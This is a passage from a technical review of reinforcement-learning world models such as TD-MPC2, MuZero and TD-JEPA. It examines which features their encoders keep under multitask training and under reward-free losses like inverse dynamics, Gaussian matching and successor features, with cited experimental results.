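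Switching from walking to running is also an easy test of the encoder. Both tasks reward the body for staying upright and moving forward, and they differ mainly in the target speed. An encoder trained on walking must already record posture and speed, which the running reward also depends on. The two-legged body's state vector has only 24 numbers and the latent state has 50, so the encoder didn't need to discard anything to save space.

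Hansen and colleagues suggest that transfer worked because similar tasks often have similar reward structures. They expect general-purpose models to gain more than TD-MPC from unrelated tasks in the same environment. A harder test would put a ball beside the walking body, give the ball no effect on reward during the first task, and then reward the agent for moving it.

### Training on several rewards

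One way to prepare an encoder for new tasks is to train it on several rewards at once. The theorem by Yu and colleagues extends directly to this case. Let K tasks share an encoder h and latent dynamics d, and give each task i its own reward head Rᵢ. Assume a deterministic environment and zero losses for every observation and action:

d(h(o), a) = h(f(o, a)) and Rᵢ(h(o)) = rᵢ(o), for i = 1, …, K

If two observations x and y share a latent state, every task gives them the same reward:

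rᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(h(x)) = Rᵢ(h(y)) = rᵢ(y)

If observations x and y share a latent state, their successors after any action also share one, as in the proof for a single reward. Grouping observations by latent state is therefore a bisimulation for all K rewards. If x and y are non-bisimilar under at least one reward, they must have different latent states, so the encoder keeps every distinction needed for any of the tasks.

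In the two-block example, a reward for red in cell 4 requires four classes, one for each position of red. Adding a reward for blue in cell 4 requires the encoder to separate blue's four positions too, for a total of 4 × 4 = 16 classes. Every arrangement is now a faithful goal, including red in cell 2 and blue in cell 3, which earns neither reward. If the blocks obstruct each other, the second reward raises the number of classes from 7 to 12. Each arrangement again has its own class, because each reward separates the arrangements that the other merges.

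The number of rewards matters less than the features they depend on. Adding rewards for red in cells 1, 2 and 3 would still leave only four classes, since none of these rewards depends on blue. A new reward that can be calculated from the old ones requires no new distinctions. For example, a reward for having both blocks in cell 4 is r₁ × r₂, so an encoder that supports both original rewards already supports this one.

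The guarantee also depends on the data. Suppose blue always stays in cell 1 in the recordings for the red task, and red always stays in cell 1 in those for the blue task. Arrangements in which both blocks have moved then never appear in training, so the losses don't constrain their latent states.

The network must also be large enough to handle all its tasks. Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 models of five sizes on 80 tasks, using a fixed dataset of 545 million transitions. The average score rose from 16.0 out of 100 with 1 million parameters to 70.6 with 317 million. The latent state grew from 128 to 1,376 numbers, but the other parts of the model grew too, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from a larger latent state.

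Tasks can also interfere with each other. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compared ScaleZero, a single agent trained on 26 Atari games, with 26 specialised agents. ScaleZero had a higher mean score but a lower median. The paper attributes the lower median mainly to a few games that were hard to explore or had unusual mechanics, and concludes that some interference remained.

### How task embeddings weaken the guarantee

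When different tasks share the same observations, the agent needs to be told which reward applies. TD-MPC2 therefore learns an embedding e for each task, a vector of 96 numbers. Every network, including the encoder, takes e as an input, so the latent state is h(o, e) instead of h(o).

This removes the guarantee that one latent state keeps the distinctions needed by all tasks, because for a given e the encoder only has to support that task's reward. With the two blocks, it can record only the red block's position under the red task's embedding and only the blue block's under the blue task's. Each task then has zero loss with four latent states. The picture of red in cell 2 and blue in cell 3 still matches three wrong arrangements, whichever embedding the agent uses.

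The encoder still contains the missing information. If two arrangements have the same latent state under both embeddings, they must agree on the positions of both red and blue. A planner could therefore encode the goal picture with each embedding, predict forward in both latent spaces and add the two distances. This would make every arrangement a faithful goal again, but the planner would have to run the dynamics twice.

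A simpler design would give the embedding only to the reward head, value head and policy, and let all tasks share h(o) and d(z, a). The argument for several rewards would then hold in full. But a single latent state would have to contain everything any task needs, which could make prediction harder. TD-MPC's earlier experiment with ten Meta-World tasks added a vector identifying the task to the encoder's input, so it didn't use this design either.

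Hansen and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 tends to learn similar embeddings for tasks with similar bodies or objects, even when the objectives differ, as with opening and closing a door. If the encoder responds smoothly to the embedding, such tasks should get similar latent states, so task-specific merging may be limited in practice. But Hansen and colleagues didn't test whether the states TD-MPC2 merges depend on the task embedding, and similar embeddings alone don't show which features the encoder keeps.

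### TD-MPC2 on ten held-out tasks

Hansen and colleagues also tested whether multitask training helps TD-MPC2 learn new tasks. They trained an agent with 19 million parameters on 70 tasks from DMControl and Meta-World, then fine-tuned it separately on each of ten others. They started fine-tuning with an empty replay buffer and kept every network trainable.

Each new task started with the embedding of a related one. For example, Walker Run used the embedding for Walker Walk, and Door Unlock used the one for Door Open. After 20,000 steps, the average score, with three seeds per task, was about twice that of an agent trained from scratch. This is early in training, only 20 episodes on DMControl or 100 on Meta-World.

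The benefit varied between tasks. Hansen and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because some tasks had no close match or because the pretrained agent performed poorly on the related task, and they suspect both.

The result is good evidence that pretraining helps, but weak evidence that the pretrained latent state contained everything the new tasks needed. The encoder could have learned missing distinctions during fine-tuning, and the agent could also have benefited from its existing policy and value head. Freezing the encoder, as in the walking and running experiment, would have helped tell these explanations apart. Several new tasks were also similar to their source tasks, so they may not have needed any features the encoder had dropped.

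### MuZero on new levels and new rewards

In an earlier study, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested whether training signals that don't use reward can improve transfer. They added three such losses to MuZero, one at a time: image reconstruction, prediction of future latent states, and a contrastive loss that trained the model to recognise which observations were close together in time.

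The first tests used Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones with the same rules and rewards. MuZero's average normalised score was 0.50 without an added loss, 0.57 with reconstruction, 0.63 with the contrastive loss and 0.64 with latent prediction. The added losses evidently helped MuZero cope with new surroundings. New surroundings also affected TD-MPC's latent states in Mesbah and Wu's tests.

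The results were different when the rewards changed. Anand and colleagues trained agents from images on 10 or 45 Meta-World tasks, then tested them on tasks with other reward functions. Fine-tuning lasted 10 million steps. The table shows success rates on the new tasks.

| Training tasks | Stage | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | before fine-tuning | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 | after fine-tuning | 94.1% | 97.5% |
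| 45 | before fine-tuning | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 45 | after fine-tuning | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Pretrained agents learned the new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch. But reconstruction made little difference before fine-tuning and didn't improve performance over fine-tuning as a whole. The final success rates in the table are slightly higher with reconstruction.

A reconstruction loss trains the encoder to keep visible details that don't affect the training rewards. Its small effect therefore suggests that missing details weren't the main obstacle. Even an agent with a perfect latent state could fail before fine-tuning if it couldn't identify which outcome now earned a reward. MuZero had only 15 frames of history from which to infer the task, and Anand and colleagues suggest that a longer memory might help.

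They also suggest that the need to discover the new reward may have slowed fine-tuning more than any weakness in the model did. Two other possible causes are more closely related to dropped distinctions. The training data favoured the original tasks, and task-specific gradients may have led the model to over-represent the features those tasks needed. The experiment didn't separate these causes.

In the Procgen game Chaser, Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to reconstruct images from MuZero's latent states, without letting the decoder's gradients change those states. The decoder could recover the character's exact position from the current latent state, but not from the one predicted five steps ahead. When they added reconstruction to MuZero's own training, the decoder could recover the position from predictions several steps ahead. As in the walking and running experiment, the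 encoder seemed to keep more reusable information than the latent dynamics did. TD-MPC2 might lose less information because it has a consistency loss, which MuZero lacks.

### Agents trained on 200 tasks

*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) extends TD-MPC2 to 200 tasks in ten domains. Its agent, Newt, replaces the learned task embedding with a vector that a pretrained language model computes from a written instruction. Newt can therefore receive a description of a new task before it has any experience of that task. It also learns from demonstrations of its training tasks, but Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned it on new tasks without demonstrations.

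*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* later compared Newt with MR.Q, the agent that learns by predicting latent states, rewards and episode endings but doesn't plan. Both agents trained on the 200 tasks for 10 million steps in total, a tenth as many as in Newt's main experiments. The two sets of results use different new tasks, so scores can be compared only within each set.

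| New tasks | Agent | Before fine-tuning | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Newt, pretrained | 0.192 | 0.868 |
| 20 | trained from scratch | 0.013 | 0.480 |
| 28 | Newt, pretrained | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| 28 | MR.Q, pretrained | 0.13 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that training a TD-MPC-style model on many tasks helps it learn new ones. But the low scores before fine-tuning show that training on 200 tasks is far from enough for an agent to perform most new ones immediately.

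Some of these failures came from the wording of the instructions. In six pushing tasks with unfamiliar objects, Hansen and colleagues found that Newt succeeded in 0.3% of trials when the instruction named the object correctly. When they replaced the name with "cube", a word from the training instructions, success rose to 21%. The same change reduced success on pick-and-place tasks from 10.5% to zero.

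The unfamiliar instruction must have contributed to the low success rate on the pushing tasks. The network's weights didn't change between these tests, so information that the encoder had permanently discarded can't be the only cause. But the instruction is an input to the encoder as well as to the dynamics, heads and policy, so the test doesn't show whether it made the latent state worse or made the other components use the same information less well.

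Instructions did raise Newt's average score on the training tasks, from 0.371 to 0.438. The gain was largest in domains such as RoboDesk, where the observations don't reveal which object the robot should manipulate. This shows that the agent needs some way to identify the task, but not that the encoder has to receive that information.

After 200,000 steps of fine-tuning, MR.Q kept its lead over Newt, with an average of 0.62 against 0.55, and did better on 17 of the 28 tasks. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to better representations. The result shows that good transfer doesn't require planning, but the two agents differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the latent state.

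The same paper also reports that, on one group of 12 tasks, removing MR.Q's encoder reduced the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in its representation from 89 to 21. Without the encoder, MR.Q used the raw state and the instruction vector, and 12 tasks supply only 12 different instruction vectors. The lower figure may therefore reflect the inputs themselves, so it isn't evidence that a trained encoder would have collapsed.

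Neither comparison tested a frozen encoder on a reward that depended on features irrelevant to the rewards it was trained on. *TD-JEPA* (2025) froze representations learned without a task reward and found that they often still allowed fast adaptation to a specific task.

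## Training signals that do not depend on the task reward

Several losses can keep a decoder-free encoder from collapsing without using any reward, but they preserve different information. Predicting the agent's own actions favours encoding objects that the agent can move, even if those objects never affect the reward. Losses that spread latent states out do not determine which features the encoder records. Reward prediction is still useful alongside these losses, because a task may depend on something the agent can see but not move.

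### A mug and a toy train

Suppose the robot arm's table also holds a mug that the arm can push but that never affects reward. A toy train circles on a track beside the table, out of the arm's reach. A later goal picture might show the mug in a new place, so an encoder meant for many tasks should record where the mug is. The train's position is useless unless some reward depends on it.

The table applies this test to each training signal, combined where necessary with a consistency loss.

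| Training signal | Mug (movable, no reward) | Train (visible, out of reach) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value | can drop it | can drop it |
| Inverse dynamics | must keep it if nothing else reveals the action | can drop it |
| Gaussian matching | likely to keep it if there is room | likely to keep it if there is room |
| Redundancy reduction | depends on the image embedding | depends on the image embedding |
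| Next-embedding prediction | can drop it | can drop it |
| Random function of the image | must keep it | must keep it |
| Successor features | likely to keep it if there is room | likely to keep it if there is room |

### Inverse dynamics

An inverse dynamics loss trains an extra network k to work out which action led from one observation to the next, given only their latent states:

‖k(h(o), h(o′)) − a‖²

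The gradient also trains the encoder. If the encoder is constant, k receives the same input for every transition and can do no better than output the average action. Its squared error is then the variance of the actions. For an action made of two numbers, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, that is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. This error is present from the first transition, however rare the reward is. If 1% of transitions have a reward, the squared error from predicting reward with a constant encoder is only 0.0099.

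In the example of two blocks that can pass through each other, this loss and the consistency loss together require the encoder to separate all 16 arrangements. If two positions of the blue block shared a latent state, exact latent dynamics would give them the same latent state after every push to the right, until the last two cells in the row shared one. Moving left or right between those cells would then produce the same pair of latent states, so k couldn't tell the two actions apart.

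Ivashkov and colleagues trained a world model on these two losses, without a reward, stop-gradient or target network. In their simplest test, each image showed a coloured dot, and each action moved the dot by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically. Without the inverse loss, the encoder gave every dot position the same latent state. With it, two directions in the 64-dimensional latent space accounted for almost all the variance, and the encoder mapped a square grid of dot positions to a nearly square grid of latent states.

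Further experiments varied the number of dots and which ones the action controlled. The number of latent directions with substantial variance always matched the number of quantities the agent controlled, which ranged from two to six. The encoder ignored a dot that moved at random. In a similar test with a triangle, the action controlled position but not rotation, and a decoder trained afterwards on the frozen latent states drew a blurred blob in the right place. When the action also controlled rotation, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way.

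These tests don't show that the encoder will drop everything the agent can't move. The extra dot and the uncontrolled rotation changed at random, so recording them would have raised the consistency loss. The toy train is predictable, and neither loss penalises an encoder for recording it.

### Where inverse dynamics falls short

A robot's action moves its arm directly and the mug only through the arm. If the camera shows the arm before and after the action, the arm's movement may be enough to identify the action, so the encoder can leave out the mug without making the action harder to predict. Objects that the agent moves indirectly are therefore a harder test than the dots.

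Ivashkov and colleagues' robot tasks include two such objects, a T-shaped block that a small pusher moves and a cube that a gripper moves. They fitted linear probes to read positions from the latent states of three models trained without a reward. The table gives each probe's R², where 1 is perfect.

| Feature | Inverse dynamics | Gaussian matching | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.293 |
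| T-block position | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.352 |
| T-block orientation | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.202 |
| Cube position | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.706 |

Inverse dynamics preserved information about both objects, although it was clearly weaker than Gaussian matching on the block's orientation. But the setup made this result more likely, because the data came from demonstrations and scripts that moved the object on purpose, and the inverse model k had to predict five consecutive actions from two frames. The block's position helps predict those actions because it shows where an expert pusher is heading, while the position of an incidental mug would not help.

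Even when the agent controls an object directly, the encoder may not record the object's full state. Suppose each action moves a block one cell left or right around a ring of six cells, or leaves it in place. An encoder could number the cells in order and record only the remainder when the block's cell number is divided by 3. The three actions then add 1 to the remainder, subtract 1 or leave it unchanged, wrapping around between 2 and 0, so k and the latent dynamics can both be exact. Yet each latent state covers two opposite cells, so a goal picture with the block in cell 1 also matches cell 4. Ivashkov and colleagues cite proofs that predicting actions across several steps recovers everything the agent controls in some finite environments, but they note that these proofs don't apply to their own one-step loss with continuous actions.

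The loss can also train the encoder to preserve the wrong information. If the robot in the recordings usually pushed left when a lamp was on, encoding whether the lamp is on helps predict the action. If two actions have the same visible effect, the encoder can't help k tell them apart.

In planning tests with goal images 25 steps ahead, the inverse dynamics model moved the cube successfully in 84% of trials, compared with 59% for the Gaussian-matching model. The two performed about equally on three simpler tasks. The Gaussian-matching model received one frame at a time in these tests. The original LeWorldModel uses three frames on the cube task and scored over 70% in the comparisons described earlier, so part of the gap may come from the shorter history.

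The inverse dynamics loss also needed careful tuning, as its best weight ranged from 0.1 to 30 across the four tasks. A weight of 0.1 worked best for moving between two rooms, but at that weight, planning with the model of a two-link arm did little better than chance.

### Matching latent states to a Gaussian

LeWorldModel adds a loss called SIGReg to the consistency loss and uses no stop-gradient or target network. SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution along each direction is from a standard Gaussian. If the projections match a standard Gaussian in every possible direction, the latent states must also be Gaussian, with equal spread in all dimensions.

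A constant encoder fails this test in every direction, and an encoder with dimensional collapse fails it in the directions along which its latent states don't vary. SIGReg therefore penalises both kinds of collapse directly, but it doesn't determine which features should account for the variation.

The consistency loss influences that choice. Suppose a latent coordinate with variance 1 records a feature whose correlation with its own next value is ρ, and the action doesn't help to predict it. The best linear prediction then has an error of

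1 − ρ²

which is 0.19 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.99 for ρ = 0.1. The mug's next position is predictable from the latent state and the action, and the train's is predictable from its current position, so both can have an error close to zero. The two losses give the encoder no reason to prefer the mug. A randomly flickering lamp is the worst choice, but an encoder with spare coordinates might still record it, because leaving them empty raises the SIGReg loss.

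LeWorldModel's latent states represented a movable T-shaped block well. Maes and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the block's location and angle from these states, and the predictions had correlations of 0.986 and 0.902 with the true values. A nonlinear probe raised both correlations to at least 0.99. The model learned this without a reward tied to the block, although the demonstrations all involved pushing it.

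They also measured how much the model's prediction error rose during unexpected events. It rose significantly when an object jumped to a random place, but not when an object changed colour. The agent can see colour but can't change it, and colour seems to have had little effect on these latent states. A spread-out distribution evidently doesn't give every visible feature equal weight.

LeWorldModel did worse than its competitors on the simplest task, moving a point between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that embeddings of a scene with so few degrees of freedom can't fill a 192-dimensional Gaussian. The embeddings probably weren't missing information about the scene. In Ivashkov and colleagues' version of the task, a linear probe could read the agent's position from a Gaussian-matching model with an R² of 0.996, yet planning success fell sharply for more distant goals.

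*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade et al., 2026) replaced the Gaussian with a distribution in which many coordinates are exactly zero. On the T-shaped block, this raised planning success by up to 57 percentage points when the latent dynamics network was fairly simple. With the large network that LeWorldModel normally uses, the two methods performed about equally.

Kuang and colleagues' cube experiment shows that a spread-out distribution does not determine what the set of nonzero coordinates tracks. This set changed mainly when the gripper moved (a correlation of 0.87) and much less when the cube moved (0.26). After they added a loss that kept the set more stable over time, the correlations became 0.40 for the gripper and 0.80 for the cube. Planning success didn't change, so the sizes of the coordinates probably already encoded the cube's position before the loss was added.

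### Redundancy reduction and tiny objects

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, removed the decoder from DreamerV3 and replaced its reconstruction loss with

Σᵢ(1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

The encoder turns an image into an embedding, which the model combines with its memory of earlier steps to form the latent state. A linear layer then maps the latent state to a vector with as many features as the embedding. Cᵢⱼ is the correlation, across a batch, between feature i of this vector and feature j of the embedding. The first sum trains the latent state to predict the embedding. The second penalises features that repeat each other, hence the name redundancy reduction.

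The loss penalizes both kinds of collapse. A constant latent state correlates with nothing, so with D features its loss is D. If all the features are copies of one another, every correlation is 1 and the loss is αD(D − 1). With D = 1,000 and the paper's α of 0.0005, these losses are 1,000 and about 500, while the ideal loss is zero.

The target is the encoder's own embedding, with a stop-gradient, so if the embedding leaves out the mug, the latent state can too. But the loss rescales every feature to the same variance, so a feature tracking a tiny object can count as much as one tracking the background, whereas in a reconstruction loss the object contributes only the error on its few pixels.

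To test this, Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects in five control tasks. For example, they made a ball one-twelfth of its usual size, a pole one-twentieth of its usual width and the target for a two-link arm a third of its usual size. R2-Dreamer clearly outperformed DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on these tasks. It performed about as well as those two methods on 20 standard DMControl tasks and 50 Meta-World tasks.

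This is one of the few direct comparisons with TD-MPC2 on images, but it doesn't show that reward-trained latent states lose small objects. TD-MPC2 randomly shifts its training images by a few pixels, and adding such shifts to R2-Dreamer also made it much worse on the tiny objects. R2-Dreamer kept DreamerV3's reward and value losses, which may have made it encode the shrunken objects, since they all mattered to the task. The comparison therefore doesn't test objects that don't matter to the task, such as the mug.

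Morihira and colleagues also tested a version that removed the decoder without replacing it, so only the reward, value and latent dynamics losses trained the encoder. This version scored far below R2-Dreamer on the 20 standard tasks. Reward and value prediction were evidently a poor substitute for a loss that covered the whole image embedding, though the paper reports scores rather than the rank of the latent states.

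### Removing reward gradients on Crafter

*Dreamer-CDP* also starts from DreamerV3 without its decoder. It predicts the next image embedding from the model's memory and scores the prediction û against the actual embedding u with

−cos(sg(u), û)

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. A constant embedding achieves the lowest possible loss, −1, so nothing in this loss requires the encoder to keep the mug or the train. Protection against collapse comes from the stop-gradient and from a higher learning rate for the predictor, as the linear theory recommends.

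The paper tested each part of the training on Crafter, where an agent gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. The Crafter score gives more weight to discovering rare achievements than to repeating easy ones.

| Version | Crafter score |
|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | 16.2% |
| DreamerV3, with reconstruction | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the losses that align predicted and encoded states | 6.3% |
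| Dreamer-CDP without next-embedding prediction | 3.2% |

In Dreamer-CDP, removing reward gradients lowered the score by about a fifth, compared with four-fifths for removing next-embedding prediction. Reward prediction helped, but it was far from enough on its own. The version without reward gradients still learned to predict whether an episode would continue, so it wasn't entirely free of task signals. Dreamer-CDP has a recurrent memory and learns a policy instead of planning, so the proportions could differ for TD-MPC2.

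MuDreamer, which trains its world model to predict actions and values, scored only 7.3% on Crafter. *Dreamer-CDP* attributes this to the comparatively weak training signal from Crafter's actions.

### Random targets and successor features

A random target, like the one in Yu and colleagues' object-counting experiment, has different values for almost any two images, so the encoder must keep information about both the mug and the train.

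The drawback is similar to that of reconstruction, because a random linear function with many outputs roughly preserves the relative distances between images. If one object covers 50 pixels and another covers 500 in the same colour, moving the smaller one changes the image only about a tenth as much in squared distance. Large backgrounds can therefore still dominate the loss, and unpredictable details conflict with the consistency loss.

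*TD-JEPA* prepares an agent for many rewards by predicting successor features, the discounted sums of features that the agent will encounter under a given policy. A second encoder, ψ, computes the features. For a vector w that identifies a task and its policy, the loss is

‖T(h(o), a, w) − ψ(o′) − γT(h(o′), a′, w)‖²

This is temporal-difference learning with a vector of features in place of the reward. If a new reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·ψ(o′), its value is the same weighted sum of the predictions, w·T. The agent can therefore estimate w by linear regression from examples labelled with rewards, then use the policy for that w without further training. This works only if ψ encodes what the reward depends on, such as the mug when the reward is for moving it.

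Collapse is possible here too, since a constant encoder ψ = c with the prediction T = c/(1 − γ) gives zero loss. *TD-JEPA* proves that training preserves the initial spread of the features when the predictors are linear and learn much faster than the encoders. In practice, it also adds a loss term that favours independent features. The lowest value this term can reach is −0.5 with a constant encoder, but 50 independent features can lower it to −25. Like SIGReg, the term requires the features to vary but does not specify where the variation should come from.

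TD-JEPA averaged 629 points out of 1,000 on locomotion tasks learned from images, ahead of 582 for the next-best method. But good general features for movement evidently don't guarantee good control of an object. When TD-JEPA had to move a cube using state vectors as input, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 79% for a method that predicted future latent states under the data-collecting policy.

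In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) identify another problem with sparse reward. When fewer than 1% of examples have a reward, the regression also gives weight to irrelevant features that happen to match those few examples. The predicted reward then spreads over much of the environment instead of peaking at the goal. To fix this, they scale each feature vector to a fixed length and penalize the sum of its features' absolute values. Because the penalty can't shrink the vectors, it concentrates them in fewer coordinates.

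This raised the average locomotion score with state vectors from 661 to 714, and the average success rate on navigation and manipulation tasks from 38.0% to 48.4%. Success with the cube rose to 46%. Nakshbandi and colleagues also found that the predicted reward followed progress toward the goal more closely in most of the environments they examined.

### Combining both kinds of signal

If the marked spot on the table changes place between episodes, an encoder trained with inverse dynamics can drop it, because the arm can't move the spot and the spot doesn't reveal the arm's actions. Reward prediction doesn't let the encoder drop it, because the reward depends on where the spot is. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* found in practice that only the model trained with reward kept a relevant feature that the agent couldn't control.

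Reward prediction also helps when the latent state is small. An encoder that records the train has less room for the block, and reward prediction pushes the encoder towards recording the block. For an agent with one fixed task and frequent rewards, leaving both the mug and the train out of the latent state is an advantage.

Task gradients improved Dreamer-CDP, but they aren't always necessary. Han and colleagues kept reward and value gradients out of MPAIL2's encoder, and the agent still learned to push a block and to pick and place objects on real robots.

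For an agent that may later receive other goals, a reasonable design is to keep TD-MPC2's losses and add inverse dynamics:

TD-MPC2 loss + λ‖k(h(o), h(o′)) − a‖²

Reward and value prediction would preserve the marked spot, and action prediction would give the encoder a training signal before the first reward. The encoder is less certain to keep the mug, because the arm moves it only indirectly. Adding SIGReg or redundancy reduction would make the encoder more likely to keep the mug, but it might also keep the train.

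Some models already combine such losses. Ivashkov and colleagues describe a version of DreamerV2 that predicts actions as well as rewards and images. They also describe EB-JEPA, a reward-free model that uses inverse dynamics alongside three other regularisers. In EB-JEPA's ablations, all four helped to prevent collapse, whereas Ivashkov and colleagues' own model needed only inverse dynamics.

None of these experiments added inverse dynamics to TD-MPC2. A direct test would train TD-MPC2 with and without the inverse dynamics loss in a scene containing the mug and the train, using recordings in which the arm sometimes bumps the mug by accident. Probes could then show which objects the encoder had kept, and goal images with the mug in a new place would show whether the planner could use that information.
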